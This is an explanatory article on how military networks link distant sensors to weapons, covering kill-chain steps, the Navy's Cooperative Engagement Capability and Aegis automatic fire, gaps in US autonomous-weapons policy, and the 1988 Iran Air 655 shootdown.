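# Networked kill chains: how distant sensors are joined to weapons, from the Joint Fires Network to real-time strike across the globe

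## Kill chains, the networks that join them, and where a person decides

A kill chain is the series of steps an armed force goes through to attack a target, from detecting it to checking whether the attack worked. The six steps in US doctrine are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One crew can do all six with its own equipment, as when a tank crew sights another tank, aims, fires and checks whether it hit. In a networked kill chain, different units perform different steps. A drone may detect a vehicle, a headquarters in another country may identify it, and a launcher from a different service may fire at it from hundreds of kilometres away from either. Radio and satellite links carry the target's position between them, and software does a growing share of the sorting and matching that staff officers used to do with maps and telephones.

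Linking distant sensors to weapons is attractive because a crew can fire at targets its own sensors cannot detect, and can fire at moving targets before they have gone. The same links also create new ways to fail. A wrong identification at one end can spread to every weapon on the network, and a broken link can leave a launcher with nothing to aim at.

### From SAGE to the concept of 2019

The idea is almost seventy years old. In 1958 the US Air Force opened the first direction centre of SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which connected radars across North America to very large IBM computers by telephone line. The computers tracked aircraft, and operators identified them and assigned weapons. SAGE could then steer a Bomarc, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, by radio until the missile's own radar took over near the target.

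From the late 1960s until 1973, the Air Force tried something similar against trucks. Under Igloo White, aircraft dropped acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. Relay aircraft passed the signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where analysts estimated the position of convoys and called in strikes. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed tens of thousands of trucks, but intelligence analysts heavily discounted the figures because reconnaissance found far fewer wrecks.

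Assault Breaker, a Pentagon research programme begun in 1978, paired an airborne radar with missiles that scattered smaller guided munitions over Soviet tank columns far behind the front. It never entered service as one system, but the JSTARS radar aircraft and the ATACMS missile were developed from it. Soviet theorists called the combination of radar and missiles the reconnaissance-strike complex. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff until 1984, warned that such conventional weapons would come close to nuclear ones in effect.

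In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularised the term "network-centric warfare" in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. They argued that better links spread information, that shared information gives units a shared understanding, and that such units can coordinate with fewer orders and fight better. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected in 2003 that an enemy with crude methods might knock out satellite navigation, and that forces used to the links would then have little to fall back on.

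The Pentagon's 2019 concept, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), aimed to connect every sensor in every service. It became CJADC2 when the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name, referring to allies. In a first demonstration in Florida in December 2019, fighters, a destroyer, an Army radar and an artillery unit exchanged data on simulated cruise missiles.

### One launcher, six steps

The six-step formula grew out of an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became an unofficial slogan, and the service later added "engage" and "assess". One target its planners had in mind was the mobile missile launcher, a truck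 that leaves its hiding place, stops, fires a ballistic missile and drives away.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in the edition before the May 2026 revision, describes a daily order for all air missions that takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare and usually covers 24 hours of flying. A truck-mounted launcher that appears this morning is therefore not in today's order. Staff handle it through "dynamic targeting", which follows the same steps as planned targeting but completes them in minutes when necessary.

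Suppose a radar aircraft picks up a vehicle leaving a wood. This is the find step, and it yields only a position, a time, a speed and perhaps a rough size. An analyst or a program compares the detection with the commander's priorities and decides whether it merits a closer look. A network can add detections from sensors that don't exist to gather intelligence, such as a fighter's radar or a camera in a munition. The extra detections are useful only if someone has said what matters, so the doctrine tells commanders not to ask for unfocused detection.

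In the fix step, staff or software point more sensors at the vehicle to identify it and locate it precisely. A drone's camera shows a long eight-wheeled truck, and a receiver picks up a military radio from roughly the same place. Staff or software must then decide whether these reports concern one vehicle or three. Combining the reports is called data fusion. Fusion software starts with simple plausibility tests. If the second report comes 60 seconds after the first and 400 metres away, one truck at 30 km/h could account for both. If it comes from 3 km away, one truck would have needed to travel at 180 km/h, so there are probably two trucks.

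Once the software has matched two reports, it averages their positions, giving more weight to the more accurate sensor. The standard method weights each position in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error, and the error of the combined position is 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). A radar accurate to 100 metres and a camera accurate to 50 metres together give a position accurate to about 45 metres, provided that their errors are independent. This is a modest gain in accuracy, and the greater benefit is having both the target's speed, from the radar, and its type, from the camera. The danger is that the software may match the radar's record of a bus to the camera's picture of a launcher, in which case the network would label the bus as a launcher and give it a precise position.

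Fusion produces a track, the network's running record of one object's position, speed and identity, filed under a reference number. The doctrine classifies the object first as friendly, hostile or neutral, then by type of vehicle or aircraft, and then, where possible, by what it intends to do. Position data are of fire-control quality when they are accurate and recent enough to guide a weapon; the doctrine's nearest phrase is "sufficient fidelity to permit engagement". The accuracy required depends on the weapon. A bomb that steers to fixed coordinates needs a stationary target and a position accurate to a few metres, while a missile with its own seeker only has to get close enough for the seeker to pick out the target.

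The track step keeps the record current while the truck moves. If the sensor loses the truck under trees, staff may have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step as well. A network helps because a second sensor can take over when the first runs short of fuel, and the track number stays the same. Track numbers and positions travel over a data link, a radio or satellite connection that carries tracks and orders in a fixed format. The best known is Link 16, which US and allied forces use. The tracks also feed a common operating picture, a shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and targets. A symbol on that display may be minutes old, which is recent enough to warn a convoy but too old for aiming. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists "target custody" among the terms that the May revision defines, which suggests that the Air Force considers continuous tracking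 important.

The doctrine's target step is a decision. Staff in the air operations centre check the launcher against the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when force is allowed), the law of war and the list of places nobody may strike, and they estimate the harm to civilians nearby. They also choose the weapon, a task known as weapon-target pairing, by comparing range, fuel, munitions, weather and enemy defences. Then they obtain approval. The target step can be the longest of the six. Software on a network can compare every available weapon in seconds, and can start while the launcher is still being tracked. It can speed up the legal and civilian checks only to the extent that the facts they require are already in its databases.

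In the engage step, staff confirm once more that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. With a good enough link, the network can also send the missile new positions in flight. When an armed drone finds the target itself, its crew can complete the find and fix steps almost at once and may be able to fire without lengthy coordination. A network is meant to give a distant launcher similar conditions, but the launcher then depends on every link in between.

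Assessment is the easiest step to skimp on. Sensors look for secondary explosions, movement or a burnt-out hulk, and the result is added to the target's track so that other units know whether to stop firing or fire again. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that after NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, experts had to visit the sites to learn whether aircraft had hit real vehicles or decoys, and whether Serbian troops had dragged wrecks away. If a network wrongly records a working launcher as destroyed, the launcher may drop off every unit's target list at once.

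### Why minutes matter

A truck that drives at speed v for a time t can be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. The area to search is therefore πv²t², and it grows with the square of the delay. For a launcher at 30 km/h:

| Delay since last reliable position | Farthest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 km | about 314 km² |
| 12 minutes | 6 km | about 113 km² |
| 1 minute | 500 m | about 0.8 km² |
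| 20 seconds | 167 m | about 0.09 km² |

Cutting the delay from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, a factor of 60, shrinks the area of the circle by a factor of 3,600. The circle overstates the problem somewhat because heavy trucks mostly keep to roads, but it also leaves out the error in the first position, which adds to the radius. Even so, armed forces prize a short sensor-to-shooter time, the interval between detecting a target and firing at it, mainly because the area grows with the square of the delay.

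Over Kosovo, U-2 reconnaissance aircraft could divert to photograph a new location and send the images to Beale Air Force Base in California. Analysts there studied the images and sent their findings to the operations centre at Vicenza in Italy, where officers could decide on a strike and pass the data to aircraft already orbiting near the target. At best the process took 12 minutes. General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, wanted to cut the time from the order to scan to bombs on the target to "single-digit minutes".

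His choice of end point matters because sensor-to-shooter time ends at launch, while the truck can keep moving until the weapon arrives. A cruise missile flying at 900 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 300 km, and in that time the area where the truck could be grows back to the full 314 km², however fast the network was. A claim of a kill chain measured in seconds therefore means little against a moving truck unless the weapon is close, very fast, fitted with a seeker or able to receive new positions in flight.

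Acting quickly carries risks that the table does not show. The U.S. Air Force warns that faster decisions leave less time for coordination, and that the risks include firing on friendly forces, harming civilians and having two units attack the same target. Commanders have to weigh these risks against the risk of letting the launcher fire.

### From chain to web

A fixed chain ties particular sensors to particular weapons. If its drone crashes or its launcher runs out of missiles, the chain breaks. A kill web lets any suitable sensor serve any suitable weapon. With ten sensors and ten weapons, one-to-one links make ten chains, while a web in which every sensor can feed every weapon has a hundred possible pairs. Range, data quality and incompatible radios rule out many of those pairs, but losing one sensor or launcher no longer has to end the attack.

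An exercise in March 2024 shows what the term "kill web" can cover. According to the Modern War Institute (2024), a US Army reconnaissance company on Hokkaido, in northern Japan, used small drones and electronic warfare equipment to locate targets near the coast, then passed the data to HIMARS rocket launchers on Iwo Jima and in Korea. The two serving officers who wrote the account call this a kill web and consider the concept validated at a low tactical level. Iwo Jima is about 2,000 km from Hokkaido, far beyond the range of any missile HIMARS carried at the time, so the exercise could have tested sending data and orders over that distance but not firing a missile across it.

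The obstacles the officers describe are more informative than the success. Before deploying, the two services had to arrange the sharing of secure-communications material and get permission to use radio frequencies. The officers expect larger versions to raise the question of who may order an engagement when the sensor belongs to one service, the launcher to another and the territory to an ally. More possible pairings of sensors and launchers also mean more work to keep friendly aircraft and missiles out of one another's way. They think a central authority that approves every strike would be too slow in a war, so forces need to practise delegating that authority to lower commanders and taking it back.

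### Where a person decides

Human judgment can enter a kill chain in at least four places, and the same launcher, sensors and missile can be used with any of them.

A person can approve each shot, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. An officer looks at the track, the imagery and the estimate of civilian harm, and nothing fires until the officer agrees. How useful this approval is depends on what the officer can check. An officer who has the drone's video and two minutes may notice that the supposed launcher is a crane. One who has a red symbol, a recommended weapon and ten seconds can do little except trust the software. Even with more time, people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias.

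A person can instead be "on the loop", meaning that the shot goes ahead unless they stop it. This requires an alert supervisor with enough time and a working connection. An enemy who jams the connection may remove the veto without preventing the shot. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, since replaced, addressed part of this problem by barring semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft from choosing new targets after losing communications. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not to select people as targets.

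A commander can also decide earlier, by setting firing rules. The rules might authorise the network to fire, within a marked area and until six o'clock, at any vehicle that the software classes as a launcher with 95 per cent confidence, unless it is within 500 metres of a hospital. The automatic firing modes of some warships work this way. The commander approves a class of targets in advance, and nobody assesses each target before the network fires. Air forces already give aircrews criteria to meet before they release a weapon, but a pilot applies those criteria and can decline to fire in a situation that their author did not foresee.

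A person's only decision may come at the start of the chain, when they choose what the network looks for. The commander enters "missile launchers, first priority", and software then directs the sensors, selects which detections to treat as targets, assigns the weapon and sets the time of the strike.

When a manufacturer or an armed force describes an engagement with "no direct human intervention", it usually means that people set rules in advance or chose only what to look for. An official can therefore truthfully say that humans remained in control, even though an engineer can truthfully say that no human took part in the shot. Occasionally the phrase means only that data passed from sensor to launcher without anyone retyping them, and an officer still approved the firing.

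US policy puts the stoppable shot and the rule-driven shot in one category. The current directive, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, even if a supervisor can override it. The Department of Defense requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not in itself require approval of each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

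People usually apply the American definition of an autonomous weapon to a drone or a missile, so it is hard to apply to a network. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending it to the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and commands the weapons. That seems logical, because if the test is who selects and engages targets, and software in a headquarters selects them, a rule that covers only the munition misses the decision. However, CSIS predicts that such software will soon do this without an operator and does not present it as established practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter wording to a new scheme. It also points out that some weapons can already operate autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous, so an order could change where a person decides without any change to the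 hardware.

The policy was changing in 2026. The Pentagon approved a joint targeting doctrine in April but did not publish it. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their account. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements need not conflict, because the passage on AI is in a chapter about the future.

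On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, in part to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. The update was still pending in late July.

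The usual argument for moving the person further from the shot is speed, and its strength depends heavily on the target. If an officer takes a minute to study the launcher truck, it can move at most 500 metres, and a missile with a seeker or a fresh track can often correct for that. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second covers 18 km in the same minute. A ship whose radar first detects it at 30 km has 100 seconds before impact, and less time for each missile if several arrive together.

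## Warships that fire on another platform's radar data

A ship gets little warning of a sea-skimming missile because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the sea curves away below them. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see an object is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the object in metres. A ship's radar 25 metres above the water can therefore see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 30 km, while the limit for a radar in an aircraft at 7,500 metres is about 365 km. In practice, reflections from the waves and the missile's small size shorten the aircraft radar's range. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the higher radar would extend the warning from 100 seconds to about 20 minutes at that limit.

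The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets a ship use a radar on a higher platform almost as if it were its own. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002) traces CEC to a research programme that began in 1977 on coordinating the air defences of a group of ships. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University conceived CEC and led its testing. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995), by the laboratory's staff, describes the system in detail.

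### How several radars make one track

CEC adds a processor and a radio terminal to each ship or aircraft. Suppose an early-warning aircraft flying 100 km ahead of a cruiser detects a missile. As soon as the aircraft's radar has even a tentative track, the terminal starts sending every new measurement of the missile's distance and direction, and its speed towards or away from the radar if the radar can measure it. The aircraft does not smooth or summarise the measurements first.

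The terminal's antenna points a narrow beam at one other unit at a time. The terminals' atomic clocks are synchronised to within microseconds, and every terminal calculates the same timetable, so both ends of a connection point at each other at the same time. If two ships lose contact, all the terminals automatically revise the timetable in the same way and send the data through a third ship. The narrow beams, high power and constantly changing signal make the link hard to jam.

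The cruiser's processor then has to convert the aircraft's measurements into the cruiser's coordinates. An error of 0.1 degrees in the assumed direction of a radar shifts the calculated position of a target 60 km away by about 105 metres. The processors find such errors by comparing local and remote measurements, a procedure the Navy calls gridlock.

After this correction, each unit's own processor fuses the measurements into one track, so there is no central computer for an enemy to destroy. All units use identical algorithms, so each has the same display of air tracks, as the U.S. Department of Defense describes it, and each gives the missile the same track number.

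Sharing raw measurements helps most when every radar has a poor view. A cruiser under jamming may detect a missile on only one sweep in four and lose track of it in between. If a destroyer to the north and an aircraft overhead also detect it occasionally, the combined measurements may be enough to maintain the track. In trials off Virginia in early 1994, CEC ships kept track of targets behind jamming aircraft because their radars viewed the targets from different directions.

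Errors also spread through the network. Radars sometimes create false tracks from waves, rain or land, and *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that a rate one ship can tolerate is often too high for a network, because every ship receives the false tracks of all the others. The designers therefore added more filtering. An operator on one designated ship can also enter identification rules for the whole group, based on a target's speed, its position relative to borders and air routes, and its reply to an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Shared rules prevent two ships from labelling the same aircraft differently, but a badly written rule gives every ship the wrong identification.

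### What Link 16 leaves out

Over Link 16, by contrast, units exchange finished tracks. One ship calculates the missile's position and speed and reports them to the others. The receiving ships do not get the underlying radar measurements, so they cannot combine them with their own detections to compute a better track. If the reporting ship's radar loses the missile, the others can only extrapolate its path until another unit takes over reporting.

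Link 16 divides time into 12-second frames, and a unit commonly reports a track about once per frame. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 3.6 km in that time. A report that old can be used to send a fighter in the right direction or to direct a ship's search, but usually not to guide an interceptor. According to the laboratory, the CEC radio outperforms conventional tactical links by several orders of magnitude in nearly every category, including capacity and update rate.

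CEC works alongside Link 16, which far more types of aircraft, ship and ground unit carry. CEC ships can relay their combined tracks over Link 16, so a pilot may see a track that started in CEC without receiving data good enough to fire on. Even within CEC, units do not constantly send everything to every weapon. Slides from 2018 by NAVSEA, the command that develops and buys the Navy's ships and their combat systems, describe units distributing fire-control quality data to the weapons engaging a threat "when desired".

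### Firing at a target that only another unit sees

The simplest use of remote data is to point a ship's own radar at the target. A radar searching the whole sky has to filter out faint echoes, since most of them are noise. If CEC supplies a missile's exact position, the radar can direct a single powerful pulse at that spot and accept a weaker echo. The ship detects the missile sooner and then fires on its own data.

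In an engagement on remote data, the firing ship may never detect the target. Once an operator or the ship's combat system orders the engagement, the ship tracking the target updates its track more often. The firing ship launches its interceptor, then uses the remote track to steer it for most of the flight. The SM-2, the Navy's standard air-defence missile when CEC entered testing, homes on radar energy reflected from the target, so the firing ship must also point a separate radar, called an illuminator, at the target's position in the remote track.

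The illuminator therefore limits which targets the network can engage. A ship can illuminate a target that jamming hides from its search radar, but not one below the horizon, because the Earth blocks the beam. To hit a target there, the ship needs either an aircraft to illuminate it or an interceptor with its own radar, such as the newer SM-6.

In June 1994 a carrier group with five CEC ships tested both methods near Puerto Rico. Most of the target drones dropped to sea-skimming height, and aircraft jammed the ships' radars. For the first engagement on remote data, the test team chose an easy drone at high altitude and stopped one Aegis cruiser from contributing its own radar data, so it had to rely on the other cruiser's. The team then tried much harder cases. *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* reports that the interceptors came within lethal distance of their targets in "almost all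 cases". That is a strong result for a first trial, but it comes from the system's designers and does not include a hit rate to compare with later tests.

In a 1996 Navy test in Hawaii, the cruiser *Lake Erie* shot down drones that were beyond its own radar horizon. *Mountain Top* (1997) describes the concept, in which aircraft linked by CEC would track a cruise missile and illuminate it for an interceptor launched from a ship or from land. In the test, radars on a Kauai mountain, more than 1,000 metres above the sea, stood in for the aircraft. From that height, the horizon for a missile flying at 5 metres is about 140 km away.

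On 12 September 2016 the Navy used a fighter as the distant sensor. According to NAVSEA's *Navy Conducts First Live Fire NIFC-CA Test with F-35* (2016), an unmodified Marine Corps F-35B detected a target over White Sands, New Mexico, and sent the data over its own data link to a ground station connected to USS *Desert Ship*, a land-based launch site that imitates a warship. An SM-6 fired from the site destroyed the target. The aircraft had no CEC terminal, so the test showed that the Aegis combat system could also use data from a different link.

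It was a mild test of the weapon. According to Raytheon's *U.S. Navy links Standard Missile-6 with F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2016), the target was "medium-range, medium-altitude, subsonic", and the launch crew could not see it because it was over the horizon. But if medium altitude means 3,000 metres or more, a radar at ship height on a smooth Earth could see the target from nearly 250 km away, farther than the length of the White Sands range. Mountains or the test's own arrangements probably hid it. The success is little evidence that the weapon could stop a group of fast, sea-skimming missiles under jamming.

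Geometry also limits the method in operational use. The sensor must see the target, the launcher must be within missile range, and the two must be connected, directly or through another unit. *Tactical Decision Aid for CEC Engage on Remote* (Duhon, 2002) describes planning software that maps where up to eight Aegis cruisers could hit a low-flying missile that the firing ship might not see. A commander can then move the ships to close gaps in coverage, but must do so before the attack.

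### Firing with no human action at launch

Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects their main radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Operators can order each engagement themselves or approve a launch that the computers have prepared. In a mode crews call Auto-Special, Aegis fires by itself at anything that meets conditions the crew set beforehand.

The crew writes these conditions as rules, known as doctrine statements. The Navy keeps its real settings secret, but a rule might cover any object flying below 100 metres at more than 250 metres per second, heading towards the ship, within 40 km of it and not answering the IFF challenge. On the captain's authority, an officer activates the rule and sets a separate firing switch to permit launches. The computers then compare every track with the rule. When one matches, they select an interceptor, calculate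 the launch time and fire without further action by the crew.

The Navy wanted ships to fire on another platform's radar data because of the threat from anti-ship missiles. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and American planners expected Soviet bombers and submarines to fire dozens at a carrier group at once. Suppose eight missiles come over a ship's horizon together, 30 km away, at 300 metres per second, and an officer takes 10 seconds to check each one. By the time the officer approves a shot at the eighth missile, it is 6 km away. At 800 metres per second, all eight arrive within 38 seconds, while the officer is still checking the fourth.

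Auto-Special is meant for an attack of this kind, and crews have good reason to leave it off in peacetime. The rules describe how an object behaves, which only suggests what it is. An airliner at 10,000 metres would not satisfy the example above, but a friendly fighter returning low and fast with a broken transponder could. Air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft even when people approved the launch. Leaving automatic fire off can also be dangerous. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire automatically, was on standby.

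A crew can stop Auto-Special by deactivating the rule or turning the firing switch back. US air defenders distinguish two orders for stopping fire. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to prevent those missiles from hitting, if technically possible. If an interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second and leaves the ship when the target is 30 km away, they meet after about 23 seconds, so someone has to notice the launch, recognise a mistake and give the order within that time.

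Remote data can relieve some of this pressure. If an aircraft detects the same eight missiles 150 km out, they travel 24 km during the officer's 80 seconds of checking, leaving 126 km in which to intercept them. Networked sensors therefore weaken the case for automatic fire, at least where the aircraft is in position and the interceptor has the range. They could also extend automatic fire to targets that the ship's own sensors have never detected. CEC delivers remote data in a form the combat system can use as if it were local, and its designers describe remote engagements as "essentially transparent" to the operators. An officer can open a display showing which sensors contributed to a track, but may not have time to look during an attack. Public accounts do not make clear whether the Navy allows Auto-Special to act on remote tracks alone.

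### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version remains in force, as far as outsiders can tell.

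That version requires realistic testing of hardware and software. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Operators need controls they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the human judgment the directive calls for means someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

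The main hurdle is that senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, as saying the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early scientific and technical research.

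Several kinds of weapon escape the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Many homing missiles belong here.
- Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases, an exemption kept from the 2012 directive.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels in a similar way, an exemption added in 2023.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

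Cyber weapons, mines and unguided munitions are outside the directive altogether.

Auto-Special closely fits the exemption for crewed ships, since a crew supervises it and can stop it. The fit is less certain when the ship fires on remote data, because the exemption is for "local defense". A cruiser that intercepts a missile approaching it is plainly defending itself, but it is harder to describe as local defense when the cruiser uses an aircraft's data to fire automatically at a target 150 km away to protect another ship.

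### When no single part both selects and attacks

A network can divide the work more finely than the directive seems designed to handle. For example, an aircraft might detect an object, and software at a headquarters might classify it as hostile, choose it as a target and pick a launcher on a ship. The launcher would then fire at whatever coordinates it receives. Neither the aircraft nor the headquarters software has a weapon, and the launcher does not select targets.

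The directive treats the arrangement as semi-autonomous if an officer approves each target. Software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets under this definition, as long as an operator decides which to attack. The senior review then does not apply, no matter how little the officer adds to the software's recommendation.

Without an officer, the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the weapon system. If the launcher and the headquarters software are treated separately, the launcher is not autonomous because it does not select targets, and the software is not a weapon. Yet the launcher is not semi-autonomous either, because a program chose the target and, according to the Congressional Research Service, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets "selected by a human operator". The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system includes the related equipment that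 a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. A launcher that cannot aim without the headquarters software arguably needs that software. If so, the combination selects and engages targets by itself, and the directive applies. This reading seems better, because the other would let a developer avoid review by splitting selection and engagement between two systems.

The review procedure is weaker than the policy's wording. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the organisation that proposes to develop an autonomous weapon must seek the review. In a network, one office may have bought the radar, another the launcher and a third the software, each assuming that a person would operate the system. If a unit later connects them and removes the approval step, no office has developed an autonomous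 weapon, and it is unclear who would ask for a review. The duty to report waivers would not expose the gap, because an office that thinks the rule does not apply would not request a waiver.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports a House proposal that would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The guidelines would cover the headquarters software whether or not it counted as part of a weapon. They might also address the question in Gallego's letter of how the Pentagon would keep adversaries from manipulating systems to cause friendly fire.

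International law has no special rule that settles the matter. States in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The experts' earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that selects and engages targets without human intervention in those tasks. That wording could cover a launcher and the software that commands it, though a government might argue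 that parts bought separately and connected for one operation are not "integrated".

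## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

The legal definitions depend on whether a person selects the target. A person did so in most of the shootdowns described here, and the missile still hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The oldest case is the best documented, because the ship's computers recorded data that investigators could compare with the crew's memories.

### Iran Air 655

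On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had moved at least one F-14 fighter there a week earlier. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the cruiser hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

The *Vincennes* had the Aegis combat system, but the crew fired by hand. The captain turned a firing key, and an officer pressed the wrong button several times before he found the right one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry for the U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compares the recorded data with the testimony. Times are in GMT, altitudes in feet and speeds in knots, as the crew read them.

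| Time | What the computers recorded | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft over the runway, 87 km away at 900 feet, sending code 6760. *Vincennes* numbers it 4474. | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:48 | The frigate USS *Sides* reports the same aircraft as 4131, and *Vincennes* adopts that number. | The identification supervisor looks for it in the airline timetable. |
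| 06:50 | 6,160 feet and climbing, 334 knots, still sending only code 6760. | The supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14. |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing. A British destroyer reports another aircraft as 4474. | An officer calls out "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge it. The ship tells its task force commander that it intends to fire at 37 km. |
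| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 37 km, climbing. | The captain holds fire. Radio warnings go unanswered. |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 30 km, climbing, 371 knots. | Late in this minute, an operator starts to report that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, climbing, 380 knots. | The captain turns the firing key. |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 15 km away. | The first missile hits. |

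The F-14 label began with a stray transponder reply. Airliners and military aircraft both answer identification challenges in Mode 3, while Mode 2 is for military use. The airliner sent only a Mode 3 code, but the identification supervisor also saw a Mode 2 code, 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment picked up replies from one chosen distance. He had selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the equipment stayed set to the distance of Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.

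The ship's main computer never attached code 1100 to the airliner's track. But another operator typed "F-14" beside the airliner's symbol on the large display, and the label stayed there.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the recorded altitude rose until the missile struck. They came from the tactical information coordinator, who called out the aircraft's range and altitude at every pause on the ship's internal circuit. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either confused the two figures or read out only the shrinking range, which his listeners took for altitude. The large display could not show altitude in real time, and the captain relied on spoken reports instead of his own small data screen. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, faulted the officer advising the captain on air threats for not looking at the correct altitude on the console directly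 in front of him.

Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists why the testimony differed so much from the data. They pointed to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort new evidence to fit it. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. He still judged the decision prudent, given what the crew had told the captain, and found nobody negligent.

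His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered this unlikely, since the reports of a descent began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. Without them the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that had come from a military airfield, had appeared during a gun battle, was flying towards him and did not answer.

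### One airliner, two track numbers

The ships were sharing tracks over Link 11, an older relative of Link 16. Each unit numbers the objects it detects, so two ships watching one aircraft can give it two numbers. When *Vincennes* received the frigate's report of track 4131, its computer matched it to the aircraft already numbered 4474. The computer kept the frigate's number and sent a message telling the other units to drop 4474. The software was working as it should, since each object ought to have one number.

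Three minutes later HMS *Manchester*, a destroyer about 280 km away outside the strait, joined the link and used the number 4474 to report a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on *Vincennes* who then asked the computer for the airliner by its original number would have received the strike aircraft's altitude and speed.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet but not the airliner. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores the same explanation using Fogarty's unclassified data.

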